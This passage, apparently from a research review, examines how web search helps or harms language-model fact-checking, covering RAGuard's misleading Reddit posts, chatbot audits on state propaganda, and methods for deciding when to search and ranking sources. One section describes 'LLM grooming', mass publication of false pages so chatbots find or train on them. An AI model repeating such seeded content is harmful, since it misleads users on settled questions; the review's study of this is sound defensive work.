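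- A misleading result pushes the model towards the wrong verdict through selective facts, slanted wording or missing context, and every sentence in it may be true. One true claim concerned job growth in the 2000s. The search returned accurate figures showing lower growth in 2024, and the model called the claim false.
- A fabricated result contains invented facts. A video imitating the French magazine *Le Point* said that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally. In a test for NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), Meta AI told the user that the magazine had reported this.

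A relevance filter will usually keep misleading and fabricated search results, because a page that repeats or distorts a claim is highly relevant to it. Rejecting such a page requires judging its source or content.

Zeng and colleagues noticed two common mistakes in how models read misleading text. Models mistook opinion or tone for fact, for example by treating a frustrated user's question, "Is it normal to be taxed this much?", as support for a claim about a tax rise. They also matched details without checking the context. One model used a document about an unrelated cost of $300 million to support a figure of $300 billion.

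### A test with Reddit posts

Zeng and colleagues built the RAGuard dataset to measure the harm from misleading search results. It contains 2,648 claims that US presidential candidates made between 2000 and 2024. PolitiFact rated about half of them true and the rest false. The researchers left out claims with intermediate ratings because a post can hardly mislead anyone about a half-true claim.

For each claim, GPT-4 wrote search keywords, and a Google search limited to Reddit supplied the top ten posts. The final collection has 16,331 posts averaging 161 words. GPT-4 then classified each post as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither. The researchers labelled a post "supporting" if this classification matched PolitiFact's verdict (16.4% of posts) and "misleading" if it went against the verdict (11.1%). The remaining 72.5% were "unrelated", meaning they were on a similar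 topic but not specific enough to settle the claim.

Eight models judged the claims as true or false under five conditions: with no posts, with the post most similar to the claim from the whole collection, with the five most similar posts, with posts that the Reddit search had found for that claim, and with only misleading posts. Every prompt that included posts warned that they might be irrelevant or incorrect. The table shows accuracy as a percentage.

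| Model | No posts | Most similar post | Five most similar | Posts found for the claim | Misleading posts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 56.9 | 52.7 | 49.7 | 53.9 | 44.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.5 | 59.4 | 61.4 | 61.1 | 36.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.0 | 59.1 | 58.9 | 51.6 | 26.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 61.1 | 56.7 | 57.6 | 52.4 | 30.6 |
| GPT-4o | 67.3 | 64.8 | 65.9 | 53.2 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5 | 70.1 | 68.6 | 52.6 | 36.0 |
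| DeepSeek R1 | 70.0 | 66.9 | 57.8 | 50.1 | 38.3 |
| o4-mini | 63.7 | 62.8 | 63.1 | 51.9 | 33.4 |

Every model scored best when given no posts. Adding the five most similar posts lowered accuracy by an average of 4.6 points, ranging from 12.2 points for DeepSeek R1 to 0.5 for o4-mini. The loss for o4-mini is only 14 verdicts, which could easily be chance.

Four of the models did better with five posts than with one, even though the share of claims that received at least one misleading post rose from 21.3% to 44.8%. The 44.8% figure probably overstates the danger, because only 29.8% of the claims have a post that GPT-4 found misleading about that claim. The other claims counted in the 44.8% must have received posts that GPT-4 had found misleading about a different claim.

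### How much of the drop comes from the design

With only misleading posts, every model scored below 50%, the accuracy expected from a coin toss. Zeng and colleagues chose these posts because they pointed to the wrong verdict, so a model that followed every post would score close to 0%, and one that did not use the posts would keep its claim-only accuracy. Those two scores are a better comparison than a coin toss, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 36.0% is about halfway between them.

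The paper describes misleading posts as ones that caused GPT-4 to make a wrong prediction. But in the labelling prompt, GPT-4 was asked whether it agreed with the claim "based on the document", so it could give the "wrong" answer by accurately reporting what a false post said. Either way, selecting posts like this makes a large drop likely. The selection doesn't seem to depend on quirks of GPT-4, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash mostly agreed with its labels (0.79 and 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

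The comparison also uses different sets of claims. The scores in the last column correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 1,812, the number of misleading posts. Those posts concern only 788 claims, and a claim with several misleading posts counts several times. The scores without posts cover all 2,648 claims. If the 788 claims are harder than average, some of the drop comes from their difficulty rather than from the misleading posts.

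The condition is still informative as a stress test. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet's claim-only accuracy was the same on these claims as on the full set, misleading posts overturned at least half of its correct verdicts, despite the warning in the prompt.

The conditions with the most similar posts are fairer evidence, because the search picked posts without regard to their effect on the verdict. But the search covered only Reddit posts, while a web search would also return news reports and official statistics. Google results raised the three-label accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by 5.3 points in Sahitaj and colleagues' test on PolitiFact claims, whereas Llama 3 8B lost 1.1 points when given five Reddit posts. The two tests also used different labels, but source quality is a likely reason for the opposite results.

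RAGuard therefore supports only the conclusion that these models, all now superseded, did slightly worse at checking political claims when given forum posts about them than when given no evidence.

### Corrective retrieval and a comparison with people

Corrective retrieval is meant to catch bad results before the language model uses them. A small trained model scores the relevance of each document. If the scores aren't high enough, the system searches the web and adds what it finds.

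Zeng and colleagues tried this method with Llama 2 on the posts found for each claim. Accuracy was 37.2%, compared with 50.6% without any documents. The extra web search ran in 70.1% of cases and mostly returned general sources such as Wikipedia, which are rarely enough to settle a political claim. When confidence was low, the original posts could also stay in the prompt, which then contained two sets of poor evidence.

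The method checks whether posts are relevant, not whether they are true, so a misleading post can pass. But Llama 2's fall to 37.2% is hard to interpret. The model started at chance level, so it had little relevant knowledge to begin with, and its final score is well below what guessing would achieve on evenly split claims. Answers that didn't follow the required format counted as wrong, which may explain part of the fall. Llama 2 was also not tested on the same posts without correction, so the comparison doesn't show whether the method reduced the harm or added to it.

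The researchers also asked four people to judge 64 of the claims, first from the claim alone and then with one post each. Two were experts in related fields, and two knew only the basics of US politics. The experts were highly accurate both times. The other two improved when they saw the posts, while language models got worse on the same claims. Zeng and colleagues see this as a large gap between human and machine reasoning.

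The mix of posts could also explain the results. Of the 64 posts, 36 were supporting, 20 were misleading and 8 were unrelated. Someone who knew nothing about the claims, believed every supporting or misleading post and guessed on the rest would get about 40 right (62.5%), compared with 32 by guessing on all of them. A model that started at 70% and did the same would get worse. Trusting the posts could therefore have helped the non-experts and hurt the models. The experts' steady scores are better evidence that people can resist misleading text, but there were only two experts.

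### Search-enabled chatbots and false news

Audits of commercial chatbots cover the live web, including unreliable pages. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% of the time in August 2025. Over that year, chatbots adopted live web search, and the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard blames the increase on search results from unreliable sites. The company sells reliability ratings for news sites, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

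In the same figures, the share of correct answers also rose, from 51% to 65%, if the remaining answers all rejected the false claim. Among the questions that the chatbots answered, the share of false answers rose from 26% to 35%, well short of doubling. Snippets had a similar effect on GPT-4o in Yao and colleagues' test. NewsGuard compared results from two years, not the same chatbots with and without search, so other changes to the chatbots may also have contributed.

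NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a false-claim rate of more than 28% for eleven chatbots in January 2026. Six months later, Lin and Blachez tested eleven chatbots on ten false pro-China claims for *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (2026). In response to ordinary users' questions, the chatbots repeated the claims 24% of the time in English and 33% of the time in Mandarin. For example, Mistral's chatbot said in English that there was no credible evidence that millions of Taiwanese citizens had petitioned to impeach their president. Asked the same question in Mandarin, it said the petition was real and cited Chinese state media.

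The topic mattered even more than the language. The chatbots repeated 35% of the claims about Taiwan and 20% of those about the West. Lin and Blachez suggest that international media report little local news from Taiwan, so Chinese state media dominate the search results.

For the independent audit *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, researchers put 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 in April 2025, using several runs in two countries. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim, compared with 33% in an earlier NewsGuard report on claims from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts or its scoring rules, and for mixing up answers that repeated a false claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

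The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the choice of claims can change the result greatly. Only five of the 13 prompts came from NewsGuard, and three others concerned claims that reputable media had already widely refuted. Thirteen prompts are also a small sample, however often the researchers repeat them.

Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, examined the sources that chat assistants cited rather than the assistants' verdicts. They reworded 100 claims from fact-checking articles and put them to four assistants in several ways, with web search always on.

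| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Perplexity | Qwen Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average sources per chat | 14 | 20 | 6 | 8 |
| Sources with low credibility | 2.3% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Chats that cited a disinformation source | 14% | 15% | 3.5% | 4% |
| Chats that cited a fact-checking site | 89% | 90% | 80% | 63% |

Only about 2% of the sources that the two GPT models cited were unreliable, but the models cited so many that roughly one chat in seven included a disinformation site. A citation doesn't mean that the assistant accepted the site's claims, and most chats also cited a fact-checking site that may have contained the answer. A new false claim would have no fact-check to offset the bad source.

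GPT-5 cited fewer unreliable sources when it reasoned at length before answering (0.4%, versus 2.2% otherwise). Asking as someone who believed the claim, instead of as a fact-checker, made little difference to any of the assistants.

### Chatbots compared with a page of search results

In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard compared chatbots' answers with what a person would have found by searching. They used 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran, all less than eight months old. For each one, they wrote a neutral question and a leading one, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Six chatbots with web access rejected the false narratives about three quarters of the time.

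NPR then compared how often chatbots and search engines failed to challenge a false narrative at all. A search engine failed if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the falsehood. Chatbots failed less often than search engines. The short AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often, and Bing's failed most of the time. The reason for the gap is unclear because companies use different search indexes and models, but web access alone evidently doesn't ensure that an AI system will challenge a falsehood.

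Google objected that many of the answers counted as failures contained useful context and links. Meta AI's answer about the soldiers in France, for example, presented the invented report as real, then mentioned in its sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. NPR did not count answers like this as successful.

### Gaps in coverage and deliberate seeding

False pages can dominate the search results when reliable sources have not covered the topic, a gap researchers call a data void. This can also happen when someone publishes large numbers of false pages so that chatbots will find them in a search or learn from them in training, a tactic known as LLM grooming.

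*LLMs grooming or data voids?* favours data voids over grooming as the reason chatbots cite Pravda sites. Of the 416 chatbot answers, 34 cited a Pravda site, all in response to very specific prompts about details that mainstream media had hardly covered. If mass publication had influenced the chatbots generally, Pravda sites should also have appeared in answers to broader questions.

This evidence doesn't rule out deliberate seeding, because both explanations can be true. Anyone who wants to influence chatbots will have the most success on topics nobody else covers. Vykopal and colleagues found about 130 disinformation sources in answers about the war in Ukraine, and roughly three quarters had ties to Russian propaganda outlets, including the Pravda network.

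Only four of the 34 chatbot answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Two thirds of the other 30 added a warning or linked the claim to known disinformation, but one third presented the Pravda story as one of several conflicting reports. A fabricated page can therefore do harm even when the chatbot doesn't present it as true, because it can make a settled question look open.

### People who search to check a false article

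People face the same problem when they look up a story. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, ran five experiments in which Americans judged popular news articles, most of them within two or three days of publication. Professional fact-checkers' ratings of the same articles served as the reference verdicts. In every experiment, searching online made people more likely to believe false or misleading articles, by 5.7 to 10.7 percentage points.

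In the second experiment, the same people judged an article before and after searching. Among those who had rated a false article as false or misleading, 17.6% switched to true, while only 5.8% of those who had rated it as true switched to false. At these rates, searching would help on false articles only if fewer than about 25% of people were right at the start (ignoring those who answered that they could not tell). Waiting three to six months, which gave fact-checkers more time to respond, barely reduced the effect.

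In their fifth experiment, Aslett and colleagues recorded participants' Google results. At least one unreliable site appeared for 38% of people who searched about a false article, compared with 15% of those who searched about a true one. Belief in false articles rose among people whose results included at least 10% unreliable sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. People chose their own queries, so these groups weren't random, but the pattern is consistent with poor results causing the errors.

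The wording of a query strongly affected how often it returned unreliable sites. When people pasted in the headline or link of a false article, 77% of their searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% for other queries. One article warned of an "engineered famine" caused by pandemic lockdowns. Searches that included "engineered famine" returned an unreliable site 63% of the time, while searches that included "famine" without "engineered" never did. Reliable publishers rarely use such a phrase, so searching for it tends to return sites that repeat the story.

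Automated systems that search for a claim word for word run the same risk, but a model that writes its own query can leave out the unusual phrase.

Searching also made people more likely to believe true articles, by 7.2 points in the first experiment and 15 in the fifth. Part of the effect may therefore be that searching makes people more likely to believe an article whether or not it is true. Language models showed a similar pattern in VeriTaS, where search greatly reduced the error on true claims but often increased it on false ones. On a collection with equal numbers of true and false claims, a system could become more accurate overall while also becoming more likely to accept false claims.

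Not every study of people finds this effect. *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* found that internet searches lowered the credibility that 104 participants gave to misleading videos. Plentiful reliable coverage of the pandemic doesn't seem to explain the difference, because Aslett and colleagues also ran an experiment on COVID-19 articles in June 2020, and searching raised belief in the false ones by 6.7 points.

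## Deciding when to search and which results to keep

A system can run a search only when it is likely to help check a claim, and it can drop some of the results before the model reads them.

### The break-even point

Under the fix-and-break formula, a search adds (1 − a)r correct verdicts per claim and removes ab, where a is the claim-only accuracy, r the fix rate and b the break rate. Searching therefore raises accuracy when

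r/b > a/(1 − a)

If a model is 60% accurate from the claim alone, the share of its wrong verdicts that retrieval corrects must be at least 1.5 times (0.6/0.4) the share of its right verdicts that retrieval changes to wrong ones, or overall accuracy will fall. The required ratio rises to 4 at 80% accuracy and 9 at 90%.

A model with low accuracy without evidence should nearly always search. The small model Qwen3-4B was 52.0% accurate on AVeriTeC without evidence, so the ratio needs to be only about 1.1. *ClaimCheck*, which uses this model with live web search, reached 76.4%. For that gain, the full system must have corrected at least half of the model's errors.

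The same rule works for a single claim if p, the probability that the claim-only verdict is right, replaces a. The system should search when p is below r/(r + b). In the earlier example, the fix rate was 40% and the break rate was 10%, so the threshold was 80%. At those rates, the system should still search when the claim-only verdict is 70% likely to be right.

An invented example shows what a selective system can gain. A model judges 100 claims. It is confident about 60 and gets 95% of them right. It is unsure about the other 40 and gets 60% right. The fix and break rates are again 40% and 10%.

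| | 60 confident claims | 40 unsure claims | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without search | 57 | 24 | 81 |
| Fixed by search | 1.2 | 6.4 | 7.6 |
| Broken by search | 5.7 | 2.4 | 8.1 |
| Correct with search | 52.5 | 28 | 80.5 |

Searching for every claim lowers accuracy from 81% to 80.5%. Searching only for claims the model is unsure about raises accuracy to 85% and takes 40 searches instead of 100.

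### Estimating whether a verdict is right

A system can't know p for a new claim, but it can estimate it from several signals:

- Stated confidence: the model reports how sure it is, as a percentage or a plain yes or no.
- Agreement between samples: the system asks for the verdict several times and searches if the answers differ.
- Date: the system searches if the claim concerns events after the model's training cutoff, or something that changes often, such as who runs a company.
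- Topic: the system searches where retrieval has helped before, as Deka and Singh recommend for PubMed.

Each signal can fail. Repeated answers are informative only if the model samples them at random. With random sampling switched off, one system tested by Pavlíček and colleagues gave the same reply twice for all 714 claims in one test, although it was right on only 56% of them. A model can also be confident about a fact that was true when its training data ended but no longer is.

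A model's stated confidence has to be checked against labelled claims. Researchers can group the claims by confidence and measure the accuracy, fix rate and break rate in each group. The results may not carry over to a collection with a different mix of true and false claims. In Tian and colleagues' test, GPT-4-0125 called 564 claims false without search and was right on 86% of them. If the model had behaved the same way on a collection with equal numbers of true and false claims, only 54% of its "false" verdicts would have been right. A system tuned on the original collection might skip the search for these verdicts, and it would then miss many errors on the balanced one.

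*Look It Up* (2025), a study of models with built-in web search, found that searching only when the model's confidence was low gave a good balance of accuracy and cost. But once search was on, the models' stated confidence matched their accuracy less well, which is a problem for systems that use confidence to decide whether to search again. The study recommends combining confidence with other signals, such as whether the sources agree.

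### Searching only when the model is unsure

*Towards LLM-based Fact Verification on News Claims* (Zhang and Gao, 2023) used GPT-3.5 to test HiSS, an early method for letting the model decide when to search. The model first splits a claim into parts. For the claim that Donald Trump had said he loves war, "including with nukes", one part is whether he expressed a love of war. The model then writes questions about each part and states whether it is confident of answering each one. If it answers "no", the system sends the question to Google and adds the top snippet to the prompt. It filters out results whose web addresses suggest they are fact-checks.

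Zhang and Gao compared three settings on 200 claims from RAWFC, a dataset based on Snopes articles with the labels true, false and half true. F1 was 49.8 with no searches, 54.4 when the model searched only if unsure, and 55.4 when it searched for every question. They report 53.9 for searching only if unsure in their main results. The model was confident about 690 of its 934 questions, so searching only when unsure gave most of the improvement with about a quarter of the searches.

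Searching the web for the 244 questions the model was unsure about added 4.6 points, while doing so for the 690 it was confident about added only 1.0. The model's confidence was therefore useful for predicting where a search would help. But searching on the confident questions did no measurable harm, so the selective version reduced the number of searches without improving accuracy. A one-point difference on 200 claims could also be due to chance.

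*FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024) lets the model choose at every step between giving a verdict and writing another query. The model can answer at once from memory, and it stops early if its queries become too similar. The table compares FIRE with a version that can't search and with SAFE, an earlier system that makes a fixed number of searches for every claim. The claims come from language models' answers, and the scores are macro-F1, averaged from the published results for each label.

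| Dataset and model | Never search | Search when unsure (FIRE) | Always search (SAFE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FacTool-QA, GPT-4o mini | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| FacTool-QA, GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| FELM-WK, GPT-4o mini | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| FELM-WK, GPT-4o | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| BingCheck, GPT-4o mini | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| BingCheck, GPT-4o | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

(One published F1 score for GPT-4o without search doesn't match its precision and recall, so the table uses a recalculated value.)

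Always searching worked best on FacTool-QA, which Xie and colleagues think contains rarer knowledge. On the other two datasets, GPT-4o did at least as well without searching. The datasets have only 142 to 233 claims each, so most of these differences are too small to rank the methods. In a separate test on 631 claims, forcing GPT-4o mini to search at least once nearly doubled the cost of searching without improving results.

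How often the model searched also depended on the prompt. GPT-4o mini judged most BingCheck claims without searching when it could write out its reasoning, but searched at least once for most of them when it had to answer without reasoning. The model had the same knowledge in both cases, so a confidence threshold set with one prompt may not suit another.

### A knowledge graph first, then the web

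A system can also check a database first and search the web only if necessary. The system in *Hybrid Fact-Checking that Integrates Knowledge Graphs, Large Language Models, and Search-Based Retrieval* (Kolli, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2025) starts with DBpedia, a database that stores facts as short links such as "Barack Obama, birthplace, Hawaii". It identifies the people, places and things named in the claim, looks up the facts directly linked to them and keeps the five most relevant. If these support or refute the claim, it stops. Otherwise it rewrites the claim as three to five Google queries and keeps the five most relevant snippets.

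The test used 1,000 FEVER claims labelled supported or refuted. The first four rows use GPT-4o mini throughout. The fifth adds DeBERTa, a smaller trained classifier, to judge the web snippets.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-only | 0.826 | 0.790 | 0.801 |
| DBpedia only | 0.944 | 0.734 | 0.826 |
| Web search only | 0.912 | 0.908 | 0.909 |
| DBpedia, then web search | 0.920 | 0.916 | 0.917 |
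| DBpedia, then web search with DeBERTa | 0.930 | 0.926 | 0.927 |

With GPT-4.1 mini, a stronger model, the full system reached an F1 of 0.931. Searching the web for every claim scored 0.909, so most of the gain over the claim alone came from the web. The main advantage of starting with DBpedia is that the system had to search the web for only about 23% of the claims.

The test suits this method in two ways. FEVER claims are about facts in Wikipedia, which DBpedia also draws on, so they are much more likely than disputed political statements to match a stored fact. Kolli and colleagues also removed every claim labelled "not enough information". Whenever the first stage gave that verdict, it was therefore wrong, and the web search could not replace a correct verdict with a wrong one. When they kept all three labels, accuracy was 70.2%.

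### Searching again with a new query

Sallami and Aïmeur (2026) built FakeCheckRAG, the checking system behind a browser extension. GPT-4 picks out the main fact in a claim and writes a Google query. The system takes the top ten results and removes any that come from 1,044 sites listed as unreliable. A model marks each remaining result as supporting the claim, refuting it or unrelated, and GPT-4 combines these into a verdict with a confidence score from 0 to 100. If the verdict is "not enough information" or the score is below 50, the system writes a new query and repeats the process, up to three rounds in all.

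The table shows macro-F1, averaged from the published scores for real and fake items.

| Dataset | No search | One search | Up to three searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| LIAR | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

The first search brought most of the improvement, and going beyond three rounds added almost nothing. But both datasets take their labels from PolitiFact, and Sallami and Aïmeur don't describe filtering out fact-checking sites. A second query may therefore help mainly by finding the published verdict.

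Pavlíček and colleagues found much less benefit from further searches when their small model had to search all of Wikipedia or a collection of archived web pages. They tested three methods. The first searched again if the model judged the evidence insufficient. The second planned up to three questions and searched for each. In the third, the model chose its own searches and which passages to read. The table gives accuracy as a percentage.

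| Method | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC | Model calls per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 62.0 | 57.0 | 36.0 | 1.0–1.1 |
| Search again if evidence is insufficient | 65.0 | 55.9 | 34.0 | 2.3–2.7 |
| Plan questions, then search | 63.0 | 57.0 | 37.0 | 4.6 |
| Model chooses its own searches | 66.0 | 51.6 | 42.0 | 7.7–10.9 |

None of these differences from a single search is clearly larger than chance could produce. Repeating the single-search test changed its accuracy by two to five points. In a later run with less of this random variation, searching again when the evidence seemed insufficient corrected seven verdicts and made one correct verdict wrong, a gain of two points across the 293 claims. On 714 new Wikipedia claims, the model that chose its own searches corrected 75 verdicts and made 86 correct ones wrong.

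The extra searches rarely found evidence that the first had missed. For 19 Wikipedia claims, the collection contained the complete evidence but a single search did not return all of it. Searching again or planning questions completed the evidence for at most three more claims per dataset.

The label sets may explain part of the contrast with FakeCheckRAG. Sallami and Aïmeur's items are all either real or fake, so a verdict of "not enough information" is always wrong, and searching again can't make the result worse. In Pavlíček and colleagues' test, "not enough information" is the correct label for about a third of the FEVER claims, so further evidence can lead the model to drop a correct answer. GPT-4 may also write better second queries than a small model.

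### Ranking the results

The order of the results matters when the model reads only the first few. A sparse retriever ranks text by the words it shares with the claim, while a dense retriever compares meanings. A hybrid retriever combines the two and often passes the best candidates to a reranker, a model that reads the claim and each passage together.

*Face the Facts! Evaluating RAG-based Pipelines for Professional Fact-Checking* (Russo, Menini and colleagues, 2024) compared these methods on claims checked by the British organisation Full Fact. When the collection contained Full Fact's own articles, the sparse retriever ranked the right one first for 90% of claims written in a journalistic style, and the hybrid with a reranker did so for 97%. For the same claims rewritten as social media posts, the figures were 77% and 94%. A retriever based on a language model did about as well as the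 hybrid.

Both of the better methods did much worse when the collection held only the sources the fact-checkers had cited. They found a relevant passage among the top ten for 68% of the journalistic claims and 65% of the social media versions. Reducing a social media post to its main fact before searching raised the language-model retriever's score from 65% to 69%, but lowered the hybrid's to 60%. Even this harder collection was cleaner than the open web, because Russo and colleagues had left out social media and the sources of the claims themselves.

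The best retriever also depends on the collection being searched. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, a system with dense retrieval and a reranker put 65% of the relevant scientific abstracts for SciFact claims in its top five results, compared with 22% for word matching. On AVeriTeC's web documents, the same system found 8% of the evidence in its top five, compared with 13% for word matching.

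Rewriting the evidence can also make it easier to find. A sentence such as "He took office in 2019" is of little use outside its article. Sahitaj, Kolanowski and colleagues (2026), in *From Articles to Premises*, had language models rewrite such sentences from PolitiFact articles to include the missing names and dates. This improved a standard ranking score by up to 30%. The source was again a clean collection, without the sentences that stated PolitiFact's verdict.

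### Using the credibility of the source

A relevance score doesn't distinguish reliable pages from false ones, and corrective retrieval has the same weakness. Ge, Wu and colleagues, in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, tested ways to take credibility into account. One claim they tested was that the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French national team over President Macron's comments on terrorism. Google returned an Iranian news agency's report that he had quit and a BBC article in which he called such reports "total fake".

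One dataset contains 287 claims for which human annotators confirmed that the Google results conflicted. Credibility ratings came from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. A system could drop pages from unreliable sources, add a credibility score to each passage's relevance score before ranking, or describe each source in the prompt. The table shows macro-F1 when the models answered directly.

| Use of credibility | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2 | Mistral |
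|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8 | 67.8 | 67.9 |
| Drop unreliable sources | 63.0 | 67.8 | 68.2 |
| Add credibility to the ranking score | 60.5 | 61.7 | 64.1 |
| Describe each source in the prompt | 66.5 | 68.1 | 69.8 |

Describing the source was the only method that helped all three models, but the gains were small. When Mistral also reasoned before answering, source descriptions raised its score from 68.0 to 72.4. Adding credibility to the ranking score hurt every model, probably because the most reliable publisher doesn't always have the most relevant passage.

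The test had no claim-only condition, so it doesn't show whether reading these conflicting results was better than judging the claim alone. About 82% of the claims are false, and always answering "no" would have been more accurate than any method in the table.

### Searches, money and time

The table compares the costs of the methods tested on live or saved Google results. The search counts for FIRE and SAFE are estimates based on the published costs and the price per search.

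| Method | Searches per claim | Other costs |
|---|---|---|
| HiSS (Zhang and Gao) | 1.2, or 4.7 if it always searches | Several questions per claim |
| FIRE with GPT-4o mini (Xie and colleagues) | 0.3, compared with 5 for SAFE | 0.06 cents per claim in total, compared with 0.6 for SAFE |
| FIRE with GPT-4o | 1.0, compared with 5 for SAFE | 0.7 cents per claim in total, compared with 1.7 for SAFE |
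| DBpedia first (Kolli and colleagues) | 0.7 to 1.2 | A database lookup for every claim |
| FakeCheckRAG (Sallami and Aïmeur) | 1 to 3 | About 12 model calls per search; 8 to 17 seconds per claim |
| Source descriptions (Ge and colleagues) | 1 | A credibility rating for each source |

Built-in search tools cost more per search. In *Look It Up*, GPT-5 made about one search per question, at one cent per search. With the fix and break rates from the invented example, searching for evidence on claims that a model already has a 70% chance of judging correctly would add one correct verdict per 20 searches, which would cost 20 cents.

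Time may matter more than money for a system that checks claims as people read them. Vazhentsev and colleagues estimate that retrieval can add hundreds of milliseconds to several seconds per claim. Computing a score from inside the model, as INTRA does, takes far less time. Such a score could help decide whether to search, but the researchers tested INTRA only as a replacement for searching.
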